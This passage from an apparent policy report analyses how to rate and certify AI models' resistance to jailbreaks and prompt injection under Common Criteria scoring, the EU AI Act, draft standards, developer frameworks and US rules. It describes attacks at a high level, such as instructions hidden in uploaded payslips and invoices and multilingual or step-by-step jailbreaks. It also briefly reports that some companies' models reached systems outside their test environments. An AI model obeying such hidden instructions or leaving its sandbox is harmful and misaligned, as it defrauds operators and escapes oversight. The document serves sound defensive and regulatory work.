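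The $58 is also an average over all 63 successes, whereas an attacker needs only one and has to confirm that it is reliable. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding the first success. For Grok, it was between $102 and $206 in the four areas where they found any successes, and cyber was the most expensive of the four instead of the cheapest. An attacker who fully tested every combination without a quick first check would pay $719 to $954. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every assumption they tried, but the dollar amounts changed a lot. A regulator could therefore use the ranking with some confidence, but should be wary of writing a dollar threshold into law.

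The $14,000 figure comes from the $3/n$ rule. If $n$ combinations all fail, an attacker should expect to try at least about $n/3$ before finding one that works. The estimate is $14,200 for all 12 pairings of model and area in which the team found nothing, including Grok in biology. It therefore reflects the size of the test more than the strength of the model, and a longer search without a success would have produced a higher estimate.

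FAR.AI also used these attacks to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered combination of the techniques reliably produces dangerous help in the five areas. Other developers already use defences that stop such attacks, so a developer whose model fails can't argue that the problem is unsolved.

Timm and colleagues stress that meeting the standard doesn't make a model secure. They tested only direct chats and left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies. The standard is still essentially a fixed list, although training a model on 100 million combinations would be much harder than training it on 2,000 questions.

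### The UK institute's expert hours

The UK's AI Security Institute measures how long its own experts need to jailbreak a model. In its Frontier AI Trends Report, the institute found a 40-fold difference in the effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The institute still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

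The time needed to break a model depends heavily on what the attacker wants. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the institute's red team, one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other harms. The latest models from different developers took from about 30 minutes to five hours. Developers have concentrated on the most dangerous requests, so a model that resists biological misuse for hours may not protect a retailer against refund fraud for as long.

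More recent figures are in the same range. The red team got OpenAI's then-newest chatbot to provide hacking tips in about six hours, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). According to the security company Penligent's description of OpenAI's system card (safety report) for a later model, GPT-5.6, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

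An outsider would probably need longer. During earlier work on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of its internal safety monitors. It also switched off some protections so the testers could examine others separately.

The Common Criteria table can account for such access. If an expert can break a model in six hours with public information and an ordinary computer, the attack scores only 6 points and the model fails every level. If the expert also needs closely guarded knowledge of the safeguards, the score rises to 13 (enough for level 2) or 17 (enough for level 3). But minutes and hours both score 0 for time, so the 40-fold improvement would add no points.

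Language models would need a finer scale. The table has been adapted before, for example in *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), which ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published for one type of equipment.

### Copied attacks, AI attackers and cheaper channels

An effort rating mostly measures the effort of the first successful attacker. Suppose someone spends six weeks developing the 24-point attack on the repaired assistant, then sells the finished invoice template. A buyer with no expertise can use it in a few minutes from one account, so the buyer's attack scores about 1 point.

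Let $F$ be the cost of developing an attack, $g$ the gain from each use and $c$ the cost of each use. The attack becomes profitable after $F/(g-c)$ uses. If the attack costs €10,000 to develop and €10 to use, and each refund is worth €50, the attacker breaks even after 250 refunds. Someone who gets the attack template for free profits from the first refund. GlobalPlatform calls the scaling of attacks "catastrophic" in its comparison of connected devices with smartcards.

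Smartcard evaluators partly deal with this by scoring the discovery of an attack separately from its repetition. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) gives the example of a script published on the internet. But evaluators then add the two scores, so an attack that is hard to discover and easy to repeat can still get a high total. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023) notes that the general Common Criteria method no longer makes this distinction. For AI systems, publishing the two scores separately would be more useful, since customers may face thousands of people who repeat an attack and only one who discovered it.

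AI also reduces the effort needed to discover attacks. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat UK AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. Breaking into a network is a different task from jailbreaking a model, but automated jailbreaking has advanced too. In February 2026, UK AISI described an automated method that defeated an Anthropic defence. People had spent more than 3,700 hours attacking that defence, with only one complete success.

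Attackers can also do much of their search on models they run themselves, where nobody is watching and there is no account to suspend. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* summarises an interview in which a researcher describes jailbreaks that worked on small open models and then transferred directly to leading ones.

These developments can lower a product's rating without any change to the product. If an AI agent let a layman carry out the 24-point attack in a week, with everything else the same, the score would fall to 12 and the assistant would drop from level 4 to level 2.

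A price also applies only to the attacks that testers tried. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack on FAR.AI's leaderboard, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, which a FAR.AI researcher co-wrote, mentions a universal jailbreak that made the model assist with cyberattacks. FAR.AI's estimate of more than $14,000 was therefore a minimum price only for breaking the model with random combinations from one set of techniques.

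Likewise, a certifier who tests only some channels can overstate the lowest price of an attack but never understate it, because testing another channel can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged. Someone who wants harmful information can also switch models, so a high price for attacking Claude Fable 5 offers little protection while attacking Grok 4.5 costs $58.

### What expiry dates and re-rating can repair

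An expiry date limits how long buyers rely on an old rating. EUCC certificates normally last up to five years. That may suit a smartcard, but it is far too long for a language model, because the effort needed to jailbreak the best-protected models changed 40-fold in six months. A certifier can also miss new flaws that appear before the certificate is issued, so the Swedish certification body tells evaluators to search public databases again if their last search is 30 or more days old.

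Re-rating after particular events is more useful than re-rating on a fixed date. Under a December 2025 amendment to the EUCC rules (European Commission, 2025), new threats can require a reassessment even if the product hasn't changed. The certifier may then confirm the certificate, issue one with a later expiry date, or withdraw it and possibly issue another with a different scope. The amendment also requires a new evaluation after any major change, defined as a change to the product or its environment that may reduce the assurance the certificate gives.

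For AI models, each new version should probably count as a major change. From Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5, the number of universal jailbreaks that the expert's combinations produced fell from ten to none in biology but stayed similar or rose in the other four areas.

Developers already do some of this work. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and ran new automated attacks with its latest attacking models. An independent certifier could afford to do the same for every new release. FAR.AI's random search against Grok found 63 jailbreaks at an average of $58 each, for a total of about $3,700 in model fees.

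Hosted AI systems are also easier to change than smartcards, which makers often can't update. If somebody publishes an invoice template that defeats the retailer's assistant, the retailer can switch off document uploads the same day while the certifier scores the attack again. But if a fraudster keeps the template secret, the certifier has no reason to rescore it, and the old rating will stand until the fraud is discovered or the next test happens to find the same weakness.

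## How the EU AI Act assesses resistance to attack

The EU's AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system, which the Act calls the provider, to reach an "appropriate" level of security and to show this before putting the system on the market, but it does not rate attackers.

These requirements apply only to high-risk AI, which doesn't include a retailer's assistant that just answers questions and pays small refunds. The high-risk category covers AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices, and AI for certain uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including judging whether people are creditworthy. Suppose the retailer lets the assistant decide which customers may pay in instalments. Customers now attach payslips as well as invoices, and a fraudster wants the assistant to approve credit that nobody will repay.

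### What Article 15 demands

Article 15 deals with accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs. Under paragraph 4, a system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Under paragraph 5, it must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The Act uses "robustness" for accidents and "cybersecurity" for attacks, so most of what engineers call adversarial robustness falls under cybersecurity. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) try to connect these legal terms to machine-learning research.

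Paragraph 5 also lists the attacks to prepare for. Data poisoning is manipulation of the data a model learns from, and model poisoning is tampering with ready-made components used in its training. Adversarial examples are inputs designed to make the model err, which would include a payslip with hidden instructions. Confidentiality attacks extract private information, such as records from the training data. The last item, "model flaws", is broad enough to cover almost any defect. The provider needs measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for these attacks, so passing a test before launch is not enough.

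The Act qualifies these requirements. The level of security has to be "appropriate", the technical solutions have to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", and measures against the named attacks are necessary only "where appropriate". This flexibility is reasonable because risks differ. For example, a retailer that trains a model only on its own sales records is less exposed to data poisoning than one that collects text from the web. But the provider is the first to decide what is appropriate, and its documentation may not show whether it ruled out an attack for good reason or never considered it.

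Paragraph 5 refers to attacks by "third parties", which include fraudsters but not the provider. It therefore does little about a provider that copies Volkswagen and gives testers a more cautious version of its system. An authority would have to rely on the provider's other duties, such as keeping accurate technical documentation.

Article 9 of the Act requires the provider to identify the risks of normal use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse, and to test the system before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider itself chose beforehand. Neither article expressly requires anyone to attack the system, although the Act does require adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models.

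### Who carries out the assessment

Article 43 sets a different procedure for each kind of high-risk system:

| Kind of system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as face recognition | The provider, if it follows harmonised standards in full; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as credit, hiring and education | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
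| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the law on that product requires | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, amended the Act and set the dates. The rules for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but neither the standards nor the national authorities were ready.

A provider can also go on supplying a model without an assessment if at least one unit was lawfully on the market before the cut-off date and the design has not changed significantly since. A retailer that launches its assistant just before the cut-off could therefore run it for years without an assessment. The retailer would also have a reason to avoid a thorough redesign for security, since that would end the exemption.

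A credit assistant launched after the cut-off would need an assessment, but the retailer would carry it out itself, and no outsider would have to examine the assistant before customers use it. In this procedure, called internal control, the retailer checks that its quality-management system meets the Act, examines its own technical documentation, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plans match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE marking and registers the system in an EU database.

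A notified body can demand more evidence or further tests from the provider, and it must run its own tests if it isn't satisfied with the provider's. It can also get access to the trained model and its parameters, but only after exhausting other reasonable ways of checking. Its certificate lasts up to four years for a listed use and up to five for a product.

Notified bodies will probably assess few of the listed systems, because the Act currently involves them only for biometrics. Their role in regulated products can shrink too, because some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessment if it follows the harmonised standards for that product. The European Parliament and Council kept this option for products that contain high-risk AI, provided the manufacturer also follows harmonised standards, or common specifications from the European Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements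 for high-risk systems. Manufacturers can't use the option without one or the other for robustness. Completing the standards will therefore give manufacturers clearer instructions, but in some cases it will also let them skip the only outside assessment.

The amended Act also changes who appoints the notified body in a small group of cases. Normally the provider chooses, so it can look for a lenient one. But if a company builds a biometric system on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, usually becomes responsible for the assessment. The Commission then assigns the work to a notified body, which the provider still pays, and can withdraw the assignment if the work is inadequate.

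### How far the standards have got

A provider may meet Article 15 in any way that works, but following a harmonised standard is legally safer. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, draft the standards in a joint committee. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks each standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a system following the standard meets the law, but only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", in the words of a draft Commission request to the two bodies.

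That limit protects the public if a standard leaves out a whole subject. It helps less if a standard covers attacks in general and lets the provider choose which ones to test, because the presumption could then extend to attacks that nobody tested.

The committee finished its quality management standard, EN 18286, first. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). Like ISO 27001, the standard covers a firm's management, not its products.

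The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is still a draft. The public enquiry, in which people comment through their national standards body, ran in Germany from 15 May to 15 July 2026, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* gives a forecast publication date of 12 January 2027, and the Commission reviews the standard after that.

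The standard for robustness is further behind. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, wrote a non-binding guide to fill the gap and expected a single standard to cover accuracy and robustness. The committee has since split the two. Part 4 of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* covers accuracy, and Part 5 will cover robustness. DIN's project page for Part 5, *AI trustworthiness framework*, lists 4 August 2026 as the start of work. Neither part appears in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list that Luxembourg's government published in July.

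Shortly after the Act's adoption, the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) attributed the delays to the difficulty of reaching consensus in the committees. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) raised a different complaint, that the public can see too little of how the standards are developed.

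### What the cybersecurity draft prescribes

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the May draft of prEN 18282, mainly prescribes a process. The provider describes the circumstances in which the system will operate, identifies its vulnerabilities and the threats to it, decides which risks are relevant, selects measures, tests them and documents the results. For data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, the draft groups measures by the verbs in Article 15, from "prevent" to "control".

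The draft's testing chapter covers adversarial testing, red-teaming, acceptance criteria and other topics in about four pages, and the parts on red-teaming and acceptance criteria start on the same page. This leaves little room for question banks like China's, or for separate pass marks for credit assistants and heart monitors. One part covers assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, but none of the chapter's headings mentions time, expertise, access or equipment, which Common Criteria evaluators also score. The provider will probably have to state what kind of attacker it assumed, but not meet a fixed level.

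The draft's definitions are more helpful for dealing with instructions hidden in payslips. Article 15 doesn't mention prompt injection, but the draft defines a direct form, in which the attacker types the instructions, and an indirect form, in which the attacker hides them in material the system later reads, such as documents or web pages. A retailer that follows the draft can therefore hardly claim that it was unaware of attacks through documents.

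Two principles in the draft give the provider some leeway. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider can use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. The draft also "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks", which is consistent with what red teams have found. A successful attack therefore won't by itself prove that the provider departed from the standard.

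### Whether the law should leave the test open

Tamponi and colleagues argue that the Act is so vague about robustness that providers can't tell what they have to demonstrate. When they wrote, the EU had adopted only one international document on robustness, a general overview of methods for neural networks. It defines robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no system can do. Copyright also prevents the document from being distributed freely. Without more detail, two makers of similar medical software could choose different disturbances and thresholds and both declare their products robust.

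One proposal is to set rules in several layers. General standards would set shared terms and principles, while standards for each field, such as medical imaging, would identify the disturbances that matter in that field. There would also be a repository of tests and benchmarks, to which providers could add new methods without waiting years for a revised standard.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the test open, though. Legislators agreed Article 15 before many of today's attacks on AI agents existed, but its wording on inputs designed to cause mistakes still covers hidden text in a payslip. A list of tests written at the time might have covered only noisy images. Makers also have no published list to train their systems on, and the same article has to work for AI used in lifts, exam marking and border control.

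These are good arguments against a fixed list, but not for letting the maker choose the tests. The EU's rules on attack tests for banks don't list the attacks either, but under them an outside company proposes the scenarios and an authority has to approve them. Under internal control, the retailer proposes, selects and approves the attacks itself. The Act could leave the attacks unlisted and still require somebody independent to pick them, at least for systems that criminals have an obvious reason to attack.

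### Meeting Article 15 through other cybersecurity laws

A provider can also use an EU cybersecurity certificate, issued under another law, to show that a system meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. Under Article 42(2), the system is presumed to meet the requirements that the certificate covers, provided the Official Journal lists the certification scheme. A Common Criteria certificate could in principle serve this purpose.

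The July 2026 amendment added Article 42(3), which links the AI Act to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements, from routers to phone apps. If a high-risk AI system meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of that law, authorities must deem it to comply with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. Under those conditions, the product and the manufacturer's processes must satisfy the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, and the declaration of conformity must show that the product reaches the level of protection Article 15 requires. The European Parliament and Council present the new paragraph as making an existing rule more visible, so it doesn't loosen the law.

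A system is deemed to comply only if it really meets the conditions, and an authority can dispute that it does. This holds even though "deemed" sounds stronger than "presumed", since a presumption gives way to contrary evidence. The greater danger is that assessors will concentrate on what they know. The Cyber Resilience Act requires, among other things, that products reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities and that manufacturers fix vulnerabilities that appear later. An experienced software tester will check the login page, the update mechanism and the list of outside components. All of these may be in order while the model still follows instructions in a payslip. An undiscovered weakness in how the model handles one file type isn't a "known" vulnerability, although the manufacturer has to deal with it once somebody reports it.

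Standards for this route are also at an early stage. The first one appeared on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. The retailer probably couldn't use this route anyway, because a chatbot on a website is a hosted service rather than a product. A version inside the retailer's phone app might qualify.

### The credit assistant, from design to CE mark

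If the retailer takes a general chatbot from a supplier and uses it to approve instalment plans, the retailer becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Under the amended Article 25, the supplier must then tell the retailer about known limitations and failure modes, and give it technical access for testing. This could reveal a weak channel before anyone exploits it. But the supplier can avoid this duty with one sentence in its terms of use that clearly specifies that nobody may turn the chatbot into a high-risk system.

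The retailer next writes down the assistant's intended purpose and lists foreseeable misuse. It has read the draft standard, so the list includes instructions hidden in attachments. Its engineers hide instructions in 1,000 payslips and invoices, all PDFs because most customers send PDFs. The assistant ignores every hidden instruction. The engineers record the method, the threshold and the result in the technical documentation.

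One of the assistant's 20 channels, an older type of invoice file, still fails 20% of the time. The retailer doesn't know this because it never tested that file type. Its compliance team finds an identified threat, a measure, a test and a pass in the documentation, and signs the declaration. The assistant then gets its CE marking. A fraudster who sends the older file type can expect to get credit after about five attempts.

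A notified body might have asked about other file types, but notified bodies don't assess credit assistants. A national authority can investigate later and order the retailer to repair or withdraw the assistant. The successful attack doesn't by itself prove that the retailer broke the law. The retailer can argue that its measures were appropriate to the risk and, once the Official Journal cites the standard, that it followed the standard.

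Article 72 requires the retailer to keep collecting evidence about the assistant's performance after launch, under a written monitoring plan. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for these plans by 2 September 2027. Under Article 73, the retailer must also report serious incidents, which include serious harm to health or property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A leak of customers' payslips would probably qualify, but a series of fraudulent instalment plans might not, so the authority may never learn about the older file type.

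### The ban on some image generators

The July 2026 amendment also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Many general image generators can produce such images if a user gets past the safeguards, so the legislators had to decide when the provider of a general tool breaks the law.

A provider breaches Article 5(1a) if its system is intended to produce such material. A provider without that intention also breaches it if both the material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification of the system, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that output reliably and to correct observed or reported misuse.

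None of this depends on which conditions the provider tested. Suppose a company tests its image generator with 10,000 English requests and the generator refuses them all, but users soon get it to comply by uploading a photograph and asking in Polish, in three steps. The company can offer the English tests as evidence that its safeguards were adequate, but they don't create a presumption in its favour. Following harmonised standards wouldn't create one either, because the AI Act's presumption of conformity doesn't cover banned practices.

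Under Recital 12 of the amending regulation, adequate safeguards should match the state of the art, demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, and allow for foreseeable ways of getting around them. A provider therefore has to consider adaptive attackers, at least those who use familiar methods. Translation, role-play and step-by-step requests have been publicly known for years, so a provider would struggle to argue that they were unforeseeable. It would also struggle to call its safeguards state of the art if competitors' products already resist these methods.

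The rule doesn't make providers responsible for every attack. Retraining a downloaded model to remove its safeguards would probably count as a significant technical modification, while rewording a request would not. An expert's entirely new method may be unforeseeable the first time, but once somebody reports it, the provider has to take reasonable corrective measures. Which measures are reasonable depends partly on how the provider released the system, since a provider can update its own website but can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

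"Reproducible" is harder to define, because attacks on AI systems often work only some of the time. The attacks that Jain and colleagues replayed usually worked again on the same model, so a court would probably call them reproducible. It is less clear how a court would classify a method that works once in 200 attempts, even though a script could run all 200 in a few minutes.

Checking these safeguards is legally difficult because testers must try to produce illegal material. Under Recital 13, red-teaming to assess compliance is a legitimate use where national law provides a defence, so what testers may do could differ between countries.

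Such a rule is hard on providers, who can't be sure before launch that they comply and who risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the uncertainty gives them a reason to look for weak channels, including ones that no standard mentions. Article 15 gives them less reason to look, because a provider can use the uncertainty to defend its own choice of tests. If the wording of Article 5(1a) applied to the credit assistant, the retailer could not rely on its 1,000 PDFs. Hidden instructions in documents are a well-known attack, and one that works 20% of the time is easy to reproduce. The dispute would be about whether a reasonable retailer would have checked the other file types or refused to accept them.

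## Company safety frameworks and outside auditors

The retailer rents the model in its assistant from a frontier developer, which decided under its own safety framework that the safeguards were good enough for release. That decision mostly doesn't cover the attacks the retailer never tested, because the frameworks deal with catastrophes such as biological weapons, and refund fraud is far too small a harm to fall within their scope.

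### How a developer decides that its safeguards suffice

Companies usually set a capability threshold, test a model against it, and then decide which safeguards to apply, as Anthropic did when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. After testing Opus 4, Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached this threshold, so it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

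The policy also required red-teaming to show that people with realistic access and resources were highly unlikely to consistently extract information that would greatly increase their ability to cause a catastrophe. For evidence, Anthropic mapped the ways someone might misuse the model, ran red teams against its filters and paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks. The policy left it to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to decide whether the case for the safeguards was good enough.

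Much depends on what "consistent" and "highly unlikely" mean. A jailbreak that works once in 50 tries is arguably not "consistent", and it may be of little use to someone who needs correct answers to dozens of questions about a pathogen, but it would be enough for a fraudster who wants one refund. "Highly unlikely" has no number attached, and a red team that chooses its own attempts can't use the $3/n$ rule to derive one.

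What counts as a realistic attack can also change. After the UK's AI Security Institute automated an attack on one Anthropic defence, testers of that defence could no longer assume that realistic attackers type their own prompts.

### Which attackers three frameworks cover

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* follow much the same order. Developers rewrite these documents often, so the versions matter:

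| Framework | Misuse it covers | What the safeguards must achieve | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Attackers with realistic resources are highly unlikely to get seriously useful help consistently | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks | The risk of severe harm is sufficiently low | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
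| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation | A written "safety case" shows that the risk is acceptable | An internal governance body |

All three also cover dangers that don't need a malicious user, such as AI that speeds up AI research.

Anthropic's framework is the most specific about attackers, particularly those who might steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and run it without filters. Its security standard is meant to stop most criminal gangs, terrorists and corporate spies. It explicitly excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers that specifically target the company.

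The frameworks are much vaguer about channels. None of the three versions lists the languages, file types or conversation lengths that testers must try. OpenAI's suggests kinds of evidence, including automated and expert red-teaming, jailbreak bounties and records of misuse in earlier releases, but leaves the choice to the company. As with Article 15 of the AI Act, this prevents companies from training a model to pass a published list. But it also lets a company comply after testing only English chats, as long as its own decision-makers find the evidence convincing.

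The people who apply the standard also set it, and they can change it. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its requirements, subject to some conditions, if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, which separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and relies more on regular risk reports and public goals. There may be good reasons for such changes, since a developer that holds back alone may lose customers to a less careful one without making anybody safer. But a customer who reads that a model "complies with our framework" has to find out which version that means and what it required at the time.

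### What Article 55 and the EU's Code of Practice require

The EU regulates the most capable general-purpose models separately from high-risk systems. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

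This is a duty to attack the model, which Article 15 does not impose. It doesn't require outside testers. According to a recital to the Act, the testing may be internal or external.

The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a developer that doesn't sign still has to show the EU's AI Office that it complies with Article 55 some other way. The Code's safety and security chapter asks developers to:

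- write a framework with their own criteria for acceptable risk, and release a model only if it meets them
- make safeguards robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking or retraining
- measure how far an attacker can get around the safeguards
- try as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as the expected misusers realistically would

Developers must normally also bring in qualified, independent evaluators, with two exceptions. The first applies if the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough. The second applies if the developer looked early for suitable evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. The second exception is understandable because few people can do the work, but a developer that offers poor pay and little time is more likely to find no one and so qualify for it.

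The Code is stricter than Article 15 about how testers should work, but the developer still chooses what level of risk is acceptable. The AI Office can question that choice, and the Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, test their safeguards and use third parties. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

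Before releasing a new model, a developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments under SB 53 and say how far outside evaluators took part. The law seems to allow a developer to use no outside evaluators. It also doesn't require red-teaming, but a developer that promises red-teaming in its framework has to do it.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, is similar to California's law and applies from January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that ban.

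These rules ask for different things, and a company can meet one kind while doing nothing about another:

| Rule | Duty to test adversarially | Duty to publish a framework | Duty to reach a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 55 | Yes | No | Reduce systemic risks, with no threshold |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, normally with outsiders | A summary, where necessary | Meet criteria that the developer sets |
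| SB 53 and RAISE | Only if the framework promises it | Yes | Keep the framework's promises |
| The New York ban, since removed | Not in itself | Not in itself | No unreasonable risk of critical harm |

If the law only requires a developer to test its model, the public learns that somebody tried to break the model, but not whether they succeeded. If the developer must also publish its safety framework, outsiders can notice that the framework leaves out, say, hidden instructions in documents. But a duty to publish also encourages vague promises, because a developer that promises to test 40 languages breaks the law if it tests 39, whereas one that promises "appropriate testing" is nearly impossible to catch. Only a duty to reach a result makes the developer responsible for the channels it did not test. Legislators have mostly avoided such a duty, perhaps because no developer can prove that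 it has complied.

California's fines are also small for companies of this size, at up to $1 million per violation. By the formula for random inspections, if a regulator has a 25% chance of noticing a broken promise, a $1 million fine gives a company that cares only about money a reason to spend up to $250,000 on keeping the promise. Lawsuits and damage to reputation presumably matter more than the fines.

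### The White House Accord

The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers:

1. The company runs controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended), including cyber, biological and chemical risks, during training and after release.
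2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

This is roughly how banks and listed companies organise financial control, and it makes bad news harder for managers to hide. But it mainly audits controls. If a developer has no control for instructions hidden in photographs, an auditor who only checks whether existing controls work will not test for that attack.

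Part of the Accord's first layer also addresses a different attacker, the model itself. It says that models should not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. Mascellino notes that three of the signatories had recently disclosed that their models had reached systems outside their test environments. An auditor could test thoroughly for this danger and still learn little about whether a stranger can talk the model into misbehaving.

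The Accord originally had no dates. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They must have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then, according to the White House statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post.

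Oddly, the companies will hire auditors a month before they have to finish the standards an auditor would normally judge them by. The companies also write those standards themselves, although they have agreed to meet regularly to develop common ones. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could therefore meet every deadline without an auditor having tested anything.

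The Accord also has no penalty for missing a deadline. It creates no new legal requirements, and the administration announced no way of enforcing it. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding". However, according to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described the agreement as a start.

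Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people who sell audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which provides accredited AI assurance, and would gain from a rule that favoured accredited firms. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another opinion piece from the audit trade, also calls for rules and says openly that they would protect careful auditors from being undercut.

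Their interest doesn't make the complaint wrong, but it is a reason to be wary of the remedy, particularly accreditation, which might exclude small red teams that are good at breaking models but struggle with paperwork. Desai gives the example of an evaluator that accepts a narrow scope and issues a favourable report on controls it helped to design. Under the published terms, a company could count that evaluation as its external audit.

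Desai also distinguishes between technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, and assurance professionals, who know how to check records and internal controls. Neither group can automatically do the other's job. A new product from the American accountants' institute, AICPA, and a company called AIUC tries to combine these skills. It pairs an examination of a firm's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, which the testers repeat every quarter. Quarterly retesting is better than a certificate that lasts five years, but an attack can still spread in an afternoon between tests.

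### What an auditor can see

An auditor may have access to the model alone, to its internals or to the company's records, and can miss different things in each case.

An auditor with access only to the model types prompts and reads the replies, as a customer would. Many outside attackers work in much the same way, but they have more time and there are more of them. A clean result is hard to interpret because the auditor often can't tell whether the model refused, a filter blocked the attack or the attack was badly written.

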